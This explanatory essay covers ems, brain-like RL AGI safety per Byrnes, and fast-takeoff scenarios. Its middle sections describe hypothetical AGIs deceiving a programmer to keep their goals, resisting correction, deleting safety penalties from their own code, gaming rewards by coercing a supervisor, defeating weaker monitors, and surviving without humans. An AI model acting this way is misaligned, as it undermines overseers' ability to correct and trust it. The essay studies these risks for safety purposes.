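Caplan and Hanson disagree most about growth. Caplan would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's annual growth rate, and he calls odds of one in a million "generous" for an economy that doubles every month. He points to zoning, natural resources and any crucial task that ems do badly and must leave to slower humans. Hanson replies that the same reasoning would have ruled out farming and industry, and in *Caplan Debate Status* he notes that growth rates have already jumped more than fiftyfold twice. Places that removed the obstacles might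 also come to dominate the world, which gives them a strong incentive to do so. Caplan answers that doubling every month requires overcoming an accelerating series of obstacles, not just one set. His objection exposes the weakest assumption in Hanson's model, that plentiful inputs can always make up for scarce ones. If the supply of land or permits cannot grow, extra ems add less and less output.

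Hanson and Caplan do agree about wages. In an account of their conversation published on Econlib, Caplan accepted that intelligent machines would vastly outnumber humans and earn only enough to subsist, while humans would consume well above subsistence level.

### Bets on which kind of AI comes first

Hanson expects emulations to arrive before AGI that developers build from scratch, and he has bet money on it with Matthew Barnett, an AI forecaster. The bet will be judged when fewer than 10% of American adults are working or looking for work. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median answer to *When will the US labor force participation rate fall below 10%?* is March 2072, with a range from 2043 to 2197. In October 2024, forecasters on Barnett's Metaculus question about the bet gave Hanson a 3% chance of winning.

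Hanson also announced a bet with Joshua Fox, to be settled when non-biological general intelligence, at human level or above, first routinely controls more computing power than ordinary human brains do. If emulation-based AI controls most of that power, Fox pays Hanson what $3,000 invested in S&P 500-like funds at the time of the bet is then worth. If other AI does, Hanson pays Fox. For borderline designs, the judge asks whether the system is closer to a copy of the cell connections in one particular brain or to the general algorithms found in AI journals. The bet is void if the terms no longer make sense.

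Hanson gave his reasons with the Fox bet. A human mind contains an enormous amount of detail that evolution and experience have fitted together, and the world economy has adapted to minds of that kind. Rebuilding such a system from scratch usually takes far more work than transferring it whole. Language models partly avoid this problem because they absorb much of the detail from what people wrote.

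Hanson also doubted that language models would do well commercially. He bet that OpenAI's GPT models would bring in less than $1 billion from customers before 2025. By October 2024, forecasters gave him a 1% chance of winning, and sales went far past $1 billion.

His assumption that other AI would be less than halfway to human ability when ems arrive now looks wrong, because language models are so far ahead of emulation. His wage argument then counts against his scenario, because an em that arrived after another kind of human-level AI would find work only if it cost less to run than that AI. At present, an em would need thousands of times as many chips as a language model.

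## Brain-like reinforcement learners: where their goals come from

An emulation would start with the wishes of the person whose brain it copies. Brain-like AGI would copy only how the brain learns, so it would start knowing nothing, and its builders would have to decide what it should want. Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who studies AI safety at the research organisation Astera, has worked on this problem for years. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026), he guesses that superintelligence of this kind will arrive in 5 to 25 years, though he adds that it might come sooner or later.

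### One decision, step by step

Byrnes thinks the brain runs a form of reinforcement learning that nobody has fully worked out. In the field's terms it is model-based, because it plans with predictions, and "actor-critic", because one part chooses what to do and another, the critic, estimates how well things will turn out. *The technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, revised 2026), a chapter of his online introduction to the subject, describes roughly these parts:

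| Part | What it does | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Predicts what will happen, including after a given action | Learned from scratch |
| Planner | Uses the world model to think up plans | Learned from scratch |
| Value estimate (the critic) | Guesses how much reward a plan will bring | Learned from past rewards |
| Reward function | Scores what actually happens | Code that the programmers write |

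The reward function corresponds to a person's innate drives, which make pain bad and eating when hungry good. Byrnes thinks these drives are in the hypothalamus and brainstem, and that the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, learns from scratch. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* agrees. Evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker disagree, because they think evolution built specialised modules into the cortex. If they are right, a machine that copied only the brain's learning methods would lack some of what makes people capable, and its builders would have more to work out.

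Suppose such an AGI has come to want a cure for cancer, and its programmer opens a laptop to change its goals. The planner first proposes allowing this. The world model predicts that the AGI would then stop working on cancer, which makes a cure less likely, so the value estimate is low and the AGI drops the plan. Next the planner proposes tricking the programmer into leaving the goals alone. The world model predicts more work on cancer and perhaps a cure, so the value estimate is high. The AGI keeps this plan, fills in the details and acts on it.

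The reward function then scores what happened, and the critic learns from the result. A standard rule for this is temporal-difference learning, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto described in the 1980s, years before neuroscientists recognised it in the brain's dopamine system. In a simplified form, it is

new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward + estimate for the new situation − old estimate)

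where α is a small number that sets the speed of learning. Say the AGI had valued its situation at 5, then received a reward of 1 and reached a situation it values at 7. Things went better than expected by 3. With α at 0.1, the estimate rises to 5.3, and the AGI will be slightly keener to get into that kind of situation again.

The AGI in this example deceives its programmer without malice, to achieve a goal most people share. Safety researchers call the underlying pattern, in which very different goals make the same means useful, instrumental convergence. Those means include staying switched on, keeping one's goals and gaining resources. Byrnes adds that this applies to systems with preferences about the future, and that a system could also have preferences about how it acts.

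### Emulations and game-playing programs compared

Brain-like AGI can be built without the brain scan that an emulation requires, but it then doesn't inherit a brain's innate drives. Its builders could write a reward function unlike any animal's.

The existing systems closest to brain-like AGI are two game-playing programs from Google DeepMind. AlphaZero, from 2017, had the rules of chess and Go built in and learned to play by competing against itself. Its successor, MuZero, learned its own model of each game. Byrnes thinks brain-like AGI would have more in common with MuZero than with a language model, at least where safety is concerned. He notes that if programmers set MuZero's reward permanently to zero, it would make random moves forever, because reward is the algorithm's only source of goals.

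MuZero is still far from brain-like. It learned in games that provide a score and allow millions of attempts. A brain-like AGI would have to make long plans in an open-ended world where rewards are rare, and sometimes succeed on the first try, as the engineers of the moon landing did. It would also keep learning while it worked.

### The argument from imitation

*Foom & Doom 2* (Byrnes, 2025) makes the fullest case that such a machine would be dangerous. Byrnes begins by asking why an AI that does something skilful produced that output rather than another. For a language model, he says, 99% of the answer is that people would write something similar in similar circumstances.

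He illustrates this with guessed figures for a hard mathematical proof. An untrained network would have a 10^-50 chance of writing it. Pretraining on human text raises the chance to 0.1%, training on ratings of answers raises it to 1%, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers raises it to 30%. On these figures, pretraining accounts for 47 of the 49.5 tenfold increases in the chance of success, or about 95%, and reinforcement learning mostly selects behaviour the model could already produce.

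Researchers disagree about whether this is still true in 2026. Byrnes (2026) points out in *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* that models' written reasoning remains readable, which would be surprising if reinforcement learning had remade them. *RL in Name Only*, a critique of how developers formulate this training, also finds that the usual set-up hardly needs reinforcement learning methods. But researchers at Nvidia reported that long reinforcement learning runs can discover ways of solving problems that the original model entirely lacks.

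Byrnes doubts that they showed this. Suppose a problem takes 20 correct steps in a row, and training raises the chance of getting each step right from 10% to 95%. The chance of solving the whole problem rises from 1 in 10^20 to about 36%. The model could already take every step, so in his view it has learned nothing fundamentally new, although its users would see it often solve a problem that it practically never solved before.

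A more serious difficulty is that the share of a model's abilities that comes from imitation may be a poor guide to its goals. A commenter on the 2026 post pointed out that most of what a model learns in pretraining is facts, such as which pastry a particular bakery is known for. Goals might take up very little information, so a small amount of reinforcement learning could change them a great deal. Byrnes called the commenter's overall position very reasonable. His argument for the safety of language models is therefore weaker than it seems from the 99% figure, but his argument about brain-like AGI does not depend on the exact number.

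Byrnes claims that imitation contributes nothing to brain-like AGI. When a language model is pretrained, observing that the next letter is "a" turns directly into writing "a". Brains have no such mechanism, because predicting a sound is different from sending commands to the mouth. People do copy each other, but only when they want to. A teenager may take up skateboarding if she sees someone she admires doing it, but may be put off if she despises the skateboarder. Byrnes traces this desire to copy back to reward.

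Watching people would still teach the AGI a great deal. In his example, a man called Ahmed stands in a queue and gets an ice cream a few minutes later. An observer learns what queues are for and what Ahmed wants, but has a reason to join only if they already like ice cream. Similarly, an AGI could learn from a million hours of video exactly how kind people behave and how others respond to them, and then use this knowledge to exploit people without wanting to be kind itself.

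The AGI's goals must then come from its reward function, and nobody knows how to write one that produces real concern for people. Byrnes expects an AGI without that concern to treat people like any other complicated object in its surroundings, and to be pleasant to them only as long as that served its goals. He thinks people find this hard to believe because almost everyone they have met has social drives, and because language models imitate such people.

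By the same reasoning, language models look riskier the more reinforcement learning they get. In *AI 2027*, the AIs lose their decent habits through this kind of training, whereas a brain-like learner would start without such habits.

### Rewards that miss the point

When a system earns a high reward in a way its designer did not intend, researchers call it specification gaming. In the best-known case, from OpenAI's early days, researchers trained agents to steer a boat in a racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The researchers assumed that collecting points would take the boat to the finish. Instead, the agents drove in circles, hitting the same targets again and again.

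Many reinforcement learners have exploited loopholes in their objectives. A program trained to play Tetris paused the game forever so that it could not lose. Another, playing noughts and crosses on an infinite board, requested moves so far away that its opponent's software ran out of memory and crashed. *RL & search is a terrifying way to build AGI (an FAQ)* (Byrnes, 2026) argues that such results have done no serious harm only because the programs were confined to games. Researchers could find and close each loophole, and the program could not stop them. An AGI that planned in the real world could foresee the correction and prevent it.

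A more intelligent AGI would understand what its designers meant, but that understanding would not make it care. Byrnes illustrates this with a thought experiment from the writer Scott Alexander, in which aliens arrive, explain that they created humans and made a mistake, and ask us to line up for the gene that makes us eat our children. We would fully understand what they intended and still fight them.

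It is also hard to find a reward that would be safe to maximise. If the AGI earns reward when a supervisor presses an "approve" button, it could help the supervisor, or it could kidnap the supervisor's children and demand that the supervisor keep pressing. Penalties for bad behaviour have a similar flaw, since an AGI that lies and never gets caught receives the same score as an honest one. Byrnes attributes both problems to "behaviorist" rewards, which depend only on outward actions and their results. He thinks a safe reward function would also have to respond to what the AGI is thinking.

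Developers might instead train a second AI to judge whether conduct is good. But a strong optimiser looks for whatever scores highest, and a learned judge often gives its highest scores to nonsense. When researchers searched for the images that an image classifier rated most highly, they got bizarre patterns. Byrnes suggests that a clever person who spent years practising how to get top marks from a language model would become an expert in tricking language models. Developers could penalise unusual plans, but they would be building such an AGI in order to get unusual plans.

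### Goals that generalise wrongly

Even a perfect reward function would not guarantee the right goals, because it scores events only after they happen. Before acting, the AGI relies on a value estimate learned from past experience, which may be wrong about a plan unlike any it has tried. Researchers call this kind of error goal misgeneralisation.

Usually the mistake corrects itself, because the AGI carries out the plan and the resulting reward improves its estimate. Byrnes therefore thinks people used to language models worry about this problem in many cases where it would not matter. It matters when the AGI does something irreversible, such as copying itself to outside computers or editing its own reward function. Suppose the programmers include a heavy penalty for injuring people, but the AGI has never injured anyone. The penalty has never taken effect, so it has no influence on what the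 AGI wants. If the AGI can edit its own code, it might delete the penalty as a nuisance, much as people avoid an addictive drug because they don't want to become someone who craves it.

### Learning that continues after testing

Developers can test a language model and then release it with its parameters fixed. A brain-like AGI would keep changing as it worked, so test results would apply to an earlier version of it. Its aims might also shift as it discovered new options.

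Many developers plan to have weaker, trusted AIs check the work of stronger ones. *Foom & Doom 2* gives the example of an AGI that has spent six months building a start-up. A weaker AI might try to check one decision in a thousand, but each depends on six months of experience that the checker lacks. To judge even one, it would have to learn nearly everything the AGI had learned, and might pick up the same shifted aims in the process. Examining the AGI's internal workings has a similar problem, because the examiners would have to pause it repeatedly and start over, while a less careful competitor let its own AGI run.

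The designers also have to choose whether the AGI's sense of good and bad should keep updating. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (Byrnes, 2026) describes a problem with each choice. If the AGI keeps learning from labelled examples of good and bad, new technology will eventually create situations in which the labels no longer match what the designers intended. If it stops learning from them, its understanding of the world will keep changing until the old lessons mean something else. Byrnes finds neither option acceptable and has no answer.

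### Does reward really fix the goals?

Critics associated with shard theory, an account of learned values, deny that reinforcement learning produces agents that seek reward. They argue that training strengthens whatever the system was doing when the reward came, and that the result could be a mix of separate wants, some of them kind. Byrnes accepts that the AGI might not pursue the literal reward, but replies that an agent is ruthless if it lacks concern for people, whatever else it wants. An AGI that wanted paperclips, staples and other office supplies would be no safer than one that wanted only paperclips.

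The critics might answer that an AGI could behave kindly by chance early on, earn reward for it, and become kinder. Byrnes thinks it would more likely learn to want the supervisor's smile than to be kind, because a smile is an easier concept to learn and comes closer in time to the reward. This is plausible, but nobody can test it on a brain-like AGI yet. His evidence comes mostly from game-playing agents, which had no concept of a person and so could not have cared about one. They show that rewards often fail to produce what designers intended, but not what a system that understands people well would come to value.

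Another objection is that developers could add imitation. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to *Foom & Doom 2* that if something like MuZero became the leading approach, developers would probably build language models into it. He expects many of today's safety techniques to carry over. Another commenter suggested that the AGI could start with a language model's knowledge of human values and refine it by studying people.

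Byrnes answers that gentle training methods work on language models only because pretraining has already supplied the models' abilities. Developers can then reward the behaviour they like while keeping the model close to what it learned from text. A brain-like AGI has to get its abilities from reinforcement learning itself, so the learning must be strong, and strong optimisation finds the flaws in any learned judge. This is a good reply to the proposal to use a language model as the judge. It is less convincing against a hybrid that starts out with human habits, because that system's safety would depend on how fast further training wore those habits away. Developers are free to include imitation, and they have a commercial reason to, because an AGI that started from human knowledge would be useful much sooner.

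### Copying human social drives

Byrnes does not think the problem is hopeless, because people also choose their actions by reward and planning, and most are not ruthless. He infers that something in the human reward function produces compassion, and guesses that it amounts to dozens or hundreds of lines of code. Developers would have to work out how the human version functions, because finding those lines by trial and error, as evolution did, would take too much computation. By one estimate, evolution used as much as a quadrillion training runs of GPT-5.

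Byrnes has proposed two mechanisms. "Sympathy Reward" makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that a friend is suffering. "Approval Reward" works the same way when the other person's attention is on oneself. In *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (Byrnes, 2025), he imagines talking to Zoe. He feels good if she seems to feel good, so he wants her to like him and what he is doing. Over time this grows into pride and a wish to be a certain kind of person. Byrnes would leave out the matching drives that make people enjoy an enemy's pain or pick fights.

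The AGI would need both sympathy and Approval Reward. With sympathy alone, it might maximise pleasure by strapping everyone to a table on a heroin drip. Approval Reward works against this by making the AGI care about norms and about what other people want for themselves.

To build in these drives, programmers would first have to find and label the parts of the AGI's world model that represent human emotions, perhaps after it had watched a lot of video. They would then use face and voice detectors to make sure it thinks about people's feelings when it meets them. It would experience approval by talking with chosen people. However, nobody has a full account of human emotions to guide the labelling.

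The July 2026 notes discuss three ways the plan could go wrong. The AGI might extend its sympathy to the wrong things, spending resources on the welfare of teddy bears or treating humans as humans treat bacteria. Its good conduct might depend on a fear of getting caught, which would vanish once it was far more powerful than anyone who could catch it. And over many years, its wish for human pleasure might weaken its respect for norms, for instance by gradually changing the norms.

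Byrnes responds to the second danger by pointing out that some people are honest even when no one could find out, because honesty is part of how they see themselves. An AGI that only wanted approval from people it admired would probably learn to appear honest, which is easier to learn than honesty. He therefore prefers to start from something the AGI enjoys for its own sake. If it hated confusion and loved understanding, it might come to admire others who seek the truth and take pride in doing so itself. His favourite plan is to build such an AGI, which he calls a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd". It would study the dangers of superintelligence and tell people what it found, even if they disliked it. He writes of this plan, "I hate it and expect it to fail", and prefers it only because the others look worse.

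This proposal has some substance because it names mechanisms that neuroscientists could look for. But it copies drives that evolved among people of roughly equal power and relies on them in a machine with no equals in power.

### Are language models the safer route?

Adam Marblestone thinks we may have "dodged a bullet" by commercialising language models first. He told Transformer that an AI based on neuroscience might be "pretty dangerous". An error like the boat's would be much more serious if the system were running a hospital or a power grid.

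Byrnes agrees that pretraining is safer than reinforcement learning, but he does not recommend building AGI from language models. He doubts that this is possible, and if it is, he expects the resulting AGIs to invent the more dangerous kind of AGI themselves. He also thinks developers would build them by relying less on human text and more on reinforcement learning and continual learning, which would remove the features that make current models fairly safe. Marblestone's view therefore holds for the models that companies have sold so far, but it weakens for later models as developers use more reinforcement learning.

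### Who is trying to build them

Several well-funded researchers want machines to learn from their own experience instead of human data, though not all of them are copying the brain. David Silver led reinforcement learning research at DeepMind from 2013 to 2026, including the work on AlphaZero. In April 2026 he raised over $1 billion for a start-up, Ineffable Intelligence. He is betting that superintelligence will come from systems that learn through experience and play, without imitating people. According to Transformer, the company has no product and probably won't have one for some time.

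Silver took his PhD under Richard Sutton, who co-invented temporal-difference learning and now has his own project, Oak Lab. Sutton is known for "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay arguing that general methods that scale with computing power beat building in human knowledge. Many people read it as support for larger language models. The blog youngju.dev (2026) explains why Sutton disagrees. The essay praised two methods, learning and search. Language models have scaled up learning, but they learn from human-written text, which is finite and second-hand, and they do little to create new data by interacting with the world. On this reading, they are the largest attempt yet to build in human knowledge.

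The main evidence for the approach is still AlphaZero, which beat Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, without studying any human games. This showed that a machine can surpass centuries of accumulated human chess knowledge by learning from reward alone. But chess has exact rules, a clear winner and games that take little compute to simulate, while a company or a hospital has none of these. Neither Ineffable Intelligence nor Oak Lab is known to have shown a system that learns as well in such a setting, and the successes of reinforcement learning since 2024 have mostly come from applying it to language models.

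The FAQ lists both laboratories among those trying to build AGI in the "maximally terrifying way". It also lists AMI Labs (founded by Yann LeCun), the brain-inspired AI company Numenta, and Byrnes's own employer, Astera. Byrnes singles out "The Era of Experience", an essay by Silver and Sutton, for proposing rewards that he says would have horrifying results if an AGI maximised them ruthlessly.

In a scenario, these laboratories could plausibly build an AGI that never had human values, and outsiders would have little evidence to judge them by. A start-up with a billion dollars and no product can work for years without releasing anything that others could test, and agents that play games well would look much like the ones DeepMind built a decade ago.

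## The sudden takeoff that needs little computing power

In *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025; note added July 2026), Byrnes says he thinks a small group with a handful of chips could build brain-like AGI, and that superintelligence would follow within two years, perhaps in the same week. Such a group would be even harder to monitor than a start-up with a billion dollars and no product. "Foom" is AI safety slang for a takeoff this abrupt. The idea is older than language models, and its best-known advocate is Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on the dangers of AI. Byrnes estimates that over 95% of people who work on AI safety and governance now expect a smooth path from language models instead.

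### From obscure algorithm to superintelligence

Byrnes starts from the premise that intelligence has a fairly simple core, which language models lack and nobody has found. As evidence, he notes that the genome specifying the human brain is small, and that evolution had little time to change the brain after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet people with this same brain design invented farming, science and rockets, none of which our ancestors needed on the savannah. The cortex, where Byrnes locates most of this ability, repeats roughly the same unit 100 million times. There are dozens of conflicting theories about what the unit's six or so layers do.

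Byrnes thinks an AI with this core would not need separate engineering for each job. A person who gets an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot gets better at using it within hours, without a research project, and he expects the same of an AGI. Many economists instead expect people to adapt AI to one industry after another, and many who expect AGI from language models think AIs will take over that work.

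In the scenario, the decisive algorithm begins in a minor research field. Byrnes compares that field to probabilistic programming, a way of writing statistical models as computer programs. Probabilistic programming gets the best results on a few benchmarks and has some commercial uses, but most people ignore it. At some point the new algorithm does something impressive that language models cannot do. Byrnes guesses that reaching superintelligence would then take 0 to 30 person-years of research.

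Byrnes expects so little further work because the hard part would already be over. A language model becomes useful early by imitating people, but it is then unclear how to get it far beyond what people know. A brain-like learner has no such head start. It has to learn to use language and solve intellectual problems, and any flaw that would keep it from superintelligence would probably have kept it from learning to do these things. Byrnes compares this to AlphaZero, which was hard to bring to the level of a skilled player but needed little more work to become far better than any human. Developers could then give the AGI more neurons, run it faster, make it more curious, or run many copies that share what they learn. If they got stuck, they could look for tricks in some 100,000 papers on how the brain works.

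Byrnes estimates that going from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence would take between zero and two years. Zero would mean that a single training run passes both points. He expects a run to take a couple of weeks. The superintelligence would resemble a million fast copies of the mathematician John von Neumann. They might know nothing about cryptocurrency at first, but after a day's reading they would understand it better than any human expert.

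The public would probably never use an earlier version of the system. It would be less useful than a language model until shortly before it became superintelligent. Its developers would not need revenue to pay for chips, and their engineers could make the next version much better instead of preparing a product. Byrnes doubts that even the developers would use it much. Superintelligence would therefore arrive in a world much like today's. He expects it to be indifferent to people, because nobody knows how to write a reward function that would make it care about them.

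### Why the takeoff needs no self-improvement

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom proposed a formula for how fast an AI improves. *Superintelligence 6*, part of an online reading guide to the book, gives it as:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that people or machines put into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes to days, moderate if months or years, and slow if decades or centuries. Byrnes's range covers both fast and moderate takeoffs.

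The formula allows two kinds of rapid takeoff. In *AI 2027*, improving AI is difficult and gets harder, but AIs take over the research, so the effort grows faster than the difficulty. A reader commenting on *Superintelligence 6* thought Bostrom's case for fast growth also had to depend on a huge increase in effort, because his reasons to expect low recalcitrance were weak. In Byrnes's scenario, effort can stay the same, but recalcitrance drops because someone has found a much better kind of algorithm and nobody has yet made the obvious improvements to it.

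The difference is clearest in the amount of research required. If 30 person-years remain, 15 people can finish in two years without help from AI. Byrnes reads *AI 2027* as requiring millions of person-years for the same progress. At 2 million, a company with 10,000 researchers would need 200 years. The work could be done in months only if AIs did nearly all of it.

Self-improvement could still happen in Byrnes's scenario, but it would only shorten the last stage. Yudkowsky put great weight on AIs becoming excellent AI researchers. Byrnes disagrees because he thinks an AI with that ability would already be better than people at nearly everything else.

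The formula shows how each scenario could fail. *AI 2027* fails if AIs cannot speed up research enough, and Byrnes's scenario fails if the final stage of research takes thousands of person-years instead of thirty. Nobody can measure recalcitrance in advance, so the formula cannot show which scenario is right.

### How much computing power it would take

Byrnes guesses that the new kind of AI could learn from scratch with a thousandth of the compute that developers used on language models in 2022. His example is GPT-4, which took 2×10^25 FLOP, so the new system would need 2×10^22. He also writes that a researcher with only one consumer graphics card might need "many months", which implies a smaller total, since a card that performs 10^14 operations a second gets through about 3×10^21 in a year. He actually expects researchers to use something like ten H100s. These manage about 10^15 operations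 a second each on the dense matrix arithmetic that most AI training uses, much more than in the brain simulations described earlier. At full speed, the two totals would take:

| Hardware | 2×10^22 FLOP | 3×10^21 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| One gaming card | 6 years | 1 year |
| 25 gaming cards | 3 months | 2 weeks |
| Ten H100s | 3 weeks | 4 days |

At a rent of $2 an hour per chip, the three-week run on H100s would cost about $11,000. Real training runs below the chips' full speed, but even at a third of that speed the run would cost only about $33,000.

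The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties, if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. Byrnes's larger figure is 1/500 of that threshold, and the smaller one is less than 1/3,000 of it. A single gaming card would need about 3,000 years to reach the threshold.

These figures are guesses, and the support for them is indirect. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (Byrnes, 2023) estimates the computing power needed to run an AGI that already exists. Between 10^13 and 10^14 impulses cross the brain's synapses each second. Byrnes allows one arithmetic operation per impulse, which gives at most 10^14 operations a second, about what an RTX 4090 gaming card can do. The simplest emulation described earlier needs over 10,000 times as much, because it recalculates every connection 1,000 times a second whether or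 not an impulse arrives.

He thinks the true figure could be another 100 times lower, because engineers who understood the brain's methods could program them directly. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, or it can simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator that multiplies them, which takes far longer. Similarly, one programmer struggled to make a 3-gigahertz computer imitate a Super Nintendo games console exactly, though the console ran at about 3 megahertz. Less exact imitations had worked well on the much slower computers of the 1990s.

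Byrnes gave a 75% chance that one RTX 4090 could run an AGI as capable as von Neumann at human speed, assuming developers had already spent a few years making the algorithm more efficient. The compute needed for training is even more uncertain. The ratio of training compute to running compute is about ten million times lower when estimated from brains than when extrapolated from language models, and Byrnes has no good explanation for the gap.

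### What outsiders could notice or regulate

In *AI 2027*, outsiders can follow construction sites, products and test scores for at least part of the story. In this scenario, outsiders would learn little from these. A better sign might be a widely accepted theory of what the layers of the cortex do, or a system trained without human text that solves problems language models cannot. But Byrnes estimates that such a system could appear only days before superintelligence.

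He thinks tens of thousands of groups around the world could train such a system once the method was known. Governments that knew the location of every large data centre and what it was running would be only slightly safer. The important research would be small, openly published experiments, and he considers trying to regulate them a waste of time. He points out that the United States once restricted exports of an algorithm, but it spread anyway and the courts found the restrictions unconstitutional.

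Rules based on training compute also weaken over time for language models. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a safety organisation, estimates that the compute needed to match an existing level of ability will fall about twentyfold over the next year, with an 80% range from twofold to 200-fold. If twentyfold progress continued, in about two years an ability that takes 10^25 FLOP today would take Byrnes's 2×10^22 FLOP, though regulators would already have seen the ability in a larger model.

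Byrnes also worries about anti-AI campaigns that focus on language models, because researchers who want to replace these models can present their own work as the safe alternative, often calling it "controllable" or "robust". He thinks most of them are sincere. A volunteer for the campaign group PauseAI replied that the group opposes increasing AI capabilities by any method. That answers the complaint about the group's message, but a ban would still be much easier to enforce on a few giant companies.

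Safety researchers would have to finish most of their work while the technology still looked unimportant. Many developers hope that AIs will help with alignment research. Byrnes expects that any new AI capable of helping would find it much easier to invent superintelligence than to solve alignment, because superintelligence would take only a few more improvements and alignment requires anticipating problems nobody has seen. A leading group could pause to run tests only if it kept the algorithm secret and was far ahead, and he thinks the pause would gain months at best. He advises studying brains and designing tests for isolated systems now.

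Byrnes also does not expect a balance of power between AIs to protect people. In his view, a superintelligence that appeared within two years would find many opportunities that nobody had used or guarded, such as poorly secured chips and profitable trades. Deploying weaker AGIs widely for five years beforehand would not help much, because the later system could outbid or overpower them. Even if progress came in five steps, he thinks at least one would be large enough to give the new AI or its owner a decisive lead.

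How much computing power an AI needs also affects whether it could survive without people. One commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* objected that if humans disappeared, power grids would fail within days or weeks and the AI's chips would stop. Byrnes answered that the AI could start with a single chip, a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots, which could salvage more parts and add a new copy of the AI with each chip they found. The commenter conceded that such an AI could rebuild industry, though slowly and painfully. Byrnes's answer depends on his low hardware estimate, because if controlling each robot took thousands of chips, there would be little to salvage that could run a second one.

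### If it exists, why has nobody found it?

A much better kind of AI would be worth an enormous amount of money, so one might expect someone to have found it already. Byrnes admits that sudden breakthroughs are rare where large profits are at stake. He lists a few ideas that arguably could have come years earlier, including wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025. These examples are weak evidence, because nobody had spent billions looking for ideas like wheeled suitcases. Causal inference, the study of how to infer causes from data, may be a closer case. It confused researchers for decades before Judea Pearl and others gave it a simple framework.

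One reader gave a better reason why discovery might come now. Until recently, few researchers could afford to test learning algorithms using as much computing as a human brain does in a lifetime, which is perhaps 3×10^23 operations. That much computing cost about $200,000 in 2025, and the reader expected it to cost $30,000 in 2030.

Byrnes's other example was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a proof (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). In 2025 Byrnes wrote that nobody had claimed the prize presumably because the problem was hard. But he said the proof need not be extraordinarily complicated, since many proofs look elegant once found.

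On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians ran several checkers and confirmed the proof the next day. According to *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026), Alpöge started in a simpler area, then moved to one where it seemed possible to combine two ideas. He says Claude made a key suggestion near the end.

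The proof supports one part of Byrnes's analogy, that very able people who badly want an answer can fail to find it for 167 years even though it exists. But it doesn't support his hope, or fear, that a long-missing answer will turn out to be simple. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran past 250,000 pages. Somebody may find a shorter proof, but a theorem about prime numbers can't show whether intelligence has a simple core.

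The result also casts doubt on another of Byrnes's expectations. He predicted that language models would remain ordinary research tools, like a search engine or a programming library, and that humans would discover the new kind of AI. But a model that supplies a crucial idea for the most famous problem in mathematics is more than an ordinary tool. Learning algorithms have no equivalent of Lean, but researchers can test one by running it, and if Byrnes is right about compute, each test would need little of it. AI agents could then try many designs. The discovery might come sooner than he expected, and from a company with thousands of agents instead of a group in a basement. He had already replied that he would not much care who made the discovery, because the dangerous period begins afterwards. But it matters a lot to a scenario writer, because a large AI company is easier to watch and regulate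 than an unknown group.

### Partial versions and the last stretch

Greenblatt's main objection is that a weaker version would come first. Early forms of the algorithm would be inefficient, so they would first work well only on very large computers. He expects that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, somebody would use a far bigger cluster to train a system that automates much of AI research. The first competitive system might need 1,000 times the computing of a human lifetime. That is 3×10^26 FLOP by the reader's estimate of a lifetime, which is thirty times the EU threshold and requires a large data centre.

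A simple core would not rule this out. Greenblatt thinks a 30-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, yet those models took many years to develop. AlphaZero's method also supports Byrnes less than it seems to. Greenblatt estimates from the results of AlphaGo Zero, a closely related program, that going from a skilled human's level at Go to far beyond the best human takes 30 to 300 times more compute. Go and chess programs in general took years to pass through the human range.

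Another commenter argued that evolution works by small steps, each of which has to be useful, so the brain's algorithm is probably a collection of separate improvements, perhaps twenty. On this view, researchers who found only some of them would have a mediocre or very expensive AGI. Someone else replied that people who copy a finished machine need not follow the order in which it developed. If they took apart a modern steam engine and rebuilt it piece by piece, it might not run until they added the last piece.

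Byrnes accepts that the algorithm will work badly before it works well. But he thinks this will happen while it is still obscure, because it won't impress anyone until it outdoes language models. He also expects researchers to make it efficient during that period, since nobody would wait a year for a training run that a few months of programming could shorten to weeks. He challenges critics to name the obstacle that would let an AI do impressive work but still keep it below superintelligence after hundreds of person-years of effort.

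Greenblatt's candidate is the slow accumulation of better algorithms, which appears to be what happened with language models. By one estimate, algorithms made AI training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested the main innovations of that period in small experiments and could explain a gain of less than tenfold. They estimated that untested innovations added less than another tenfold. A forum post about the work, *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, attributes most of the total to a few changes whose benefits grow with compute.

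Byrnes used these results in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026), which his July note refers to. Suppose a new network design is twice as efficient as the old one in small models and twenty times as efficient in large ones. If developers adopt it once and then build bigger models, their measured efficiency gain rises from twofold to twentyfold without any new idea. He estimates that better learning algorithms have produced perhaps a tenfold gain since 2018, not counting the adoption of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models.

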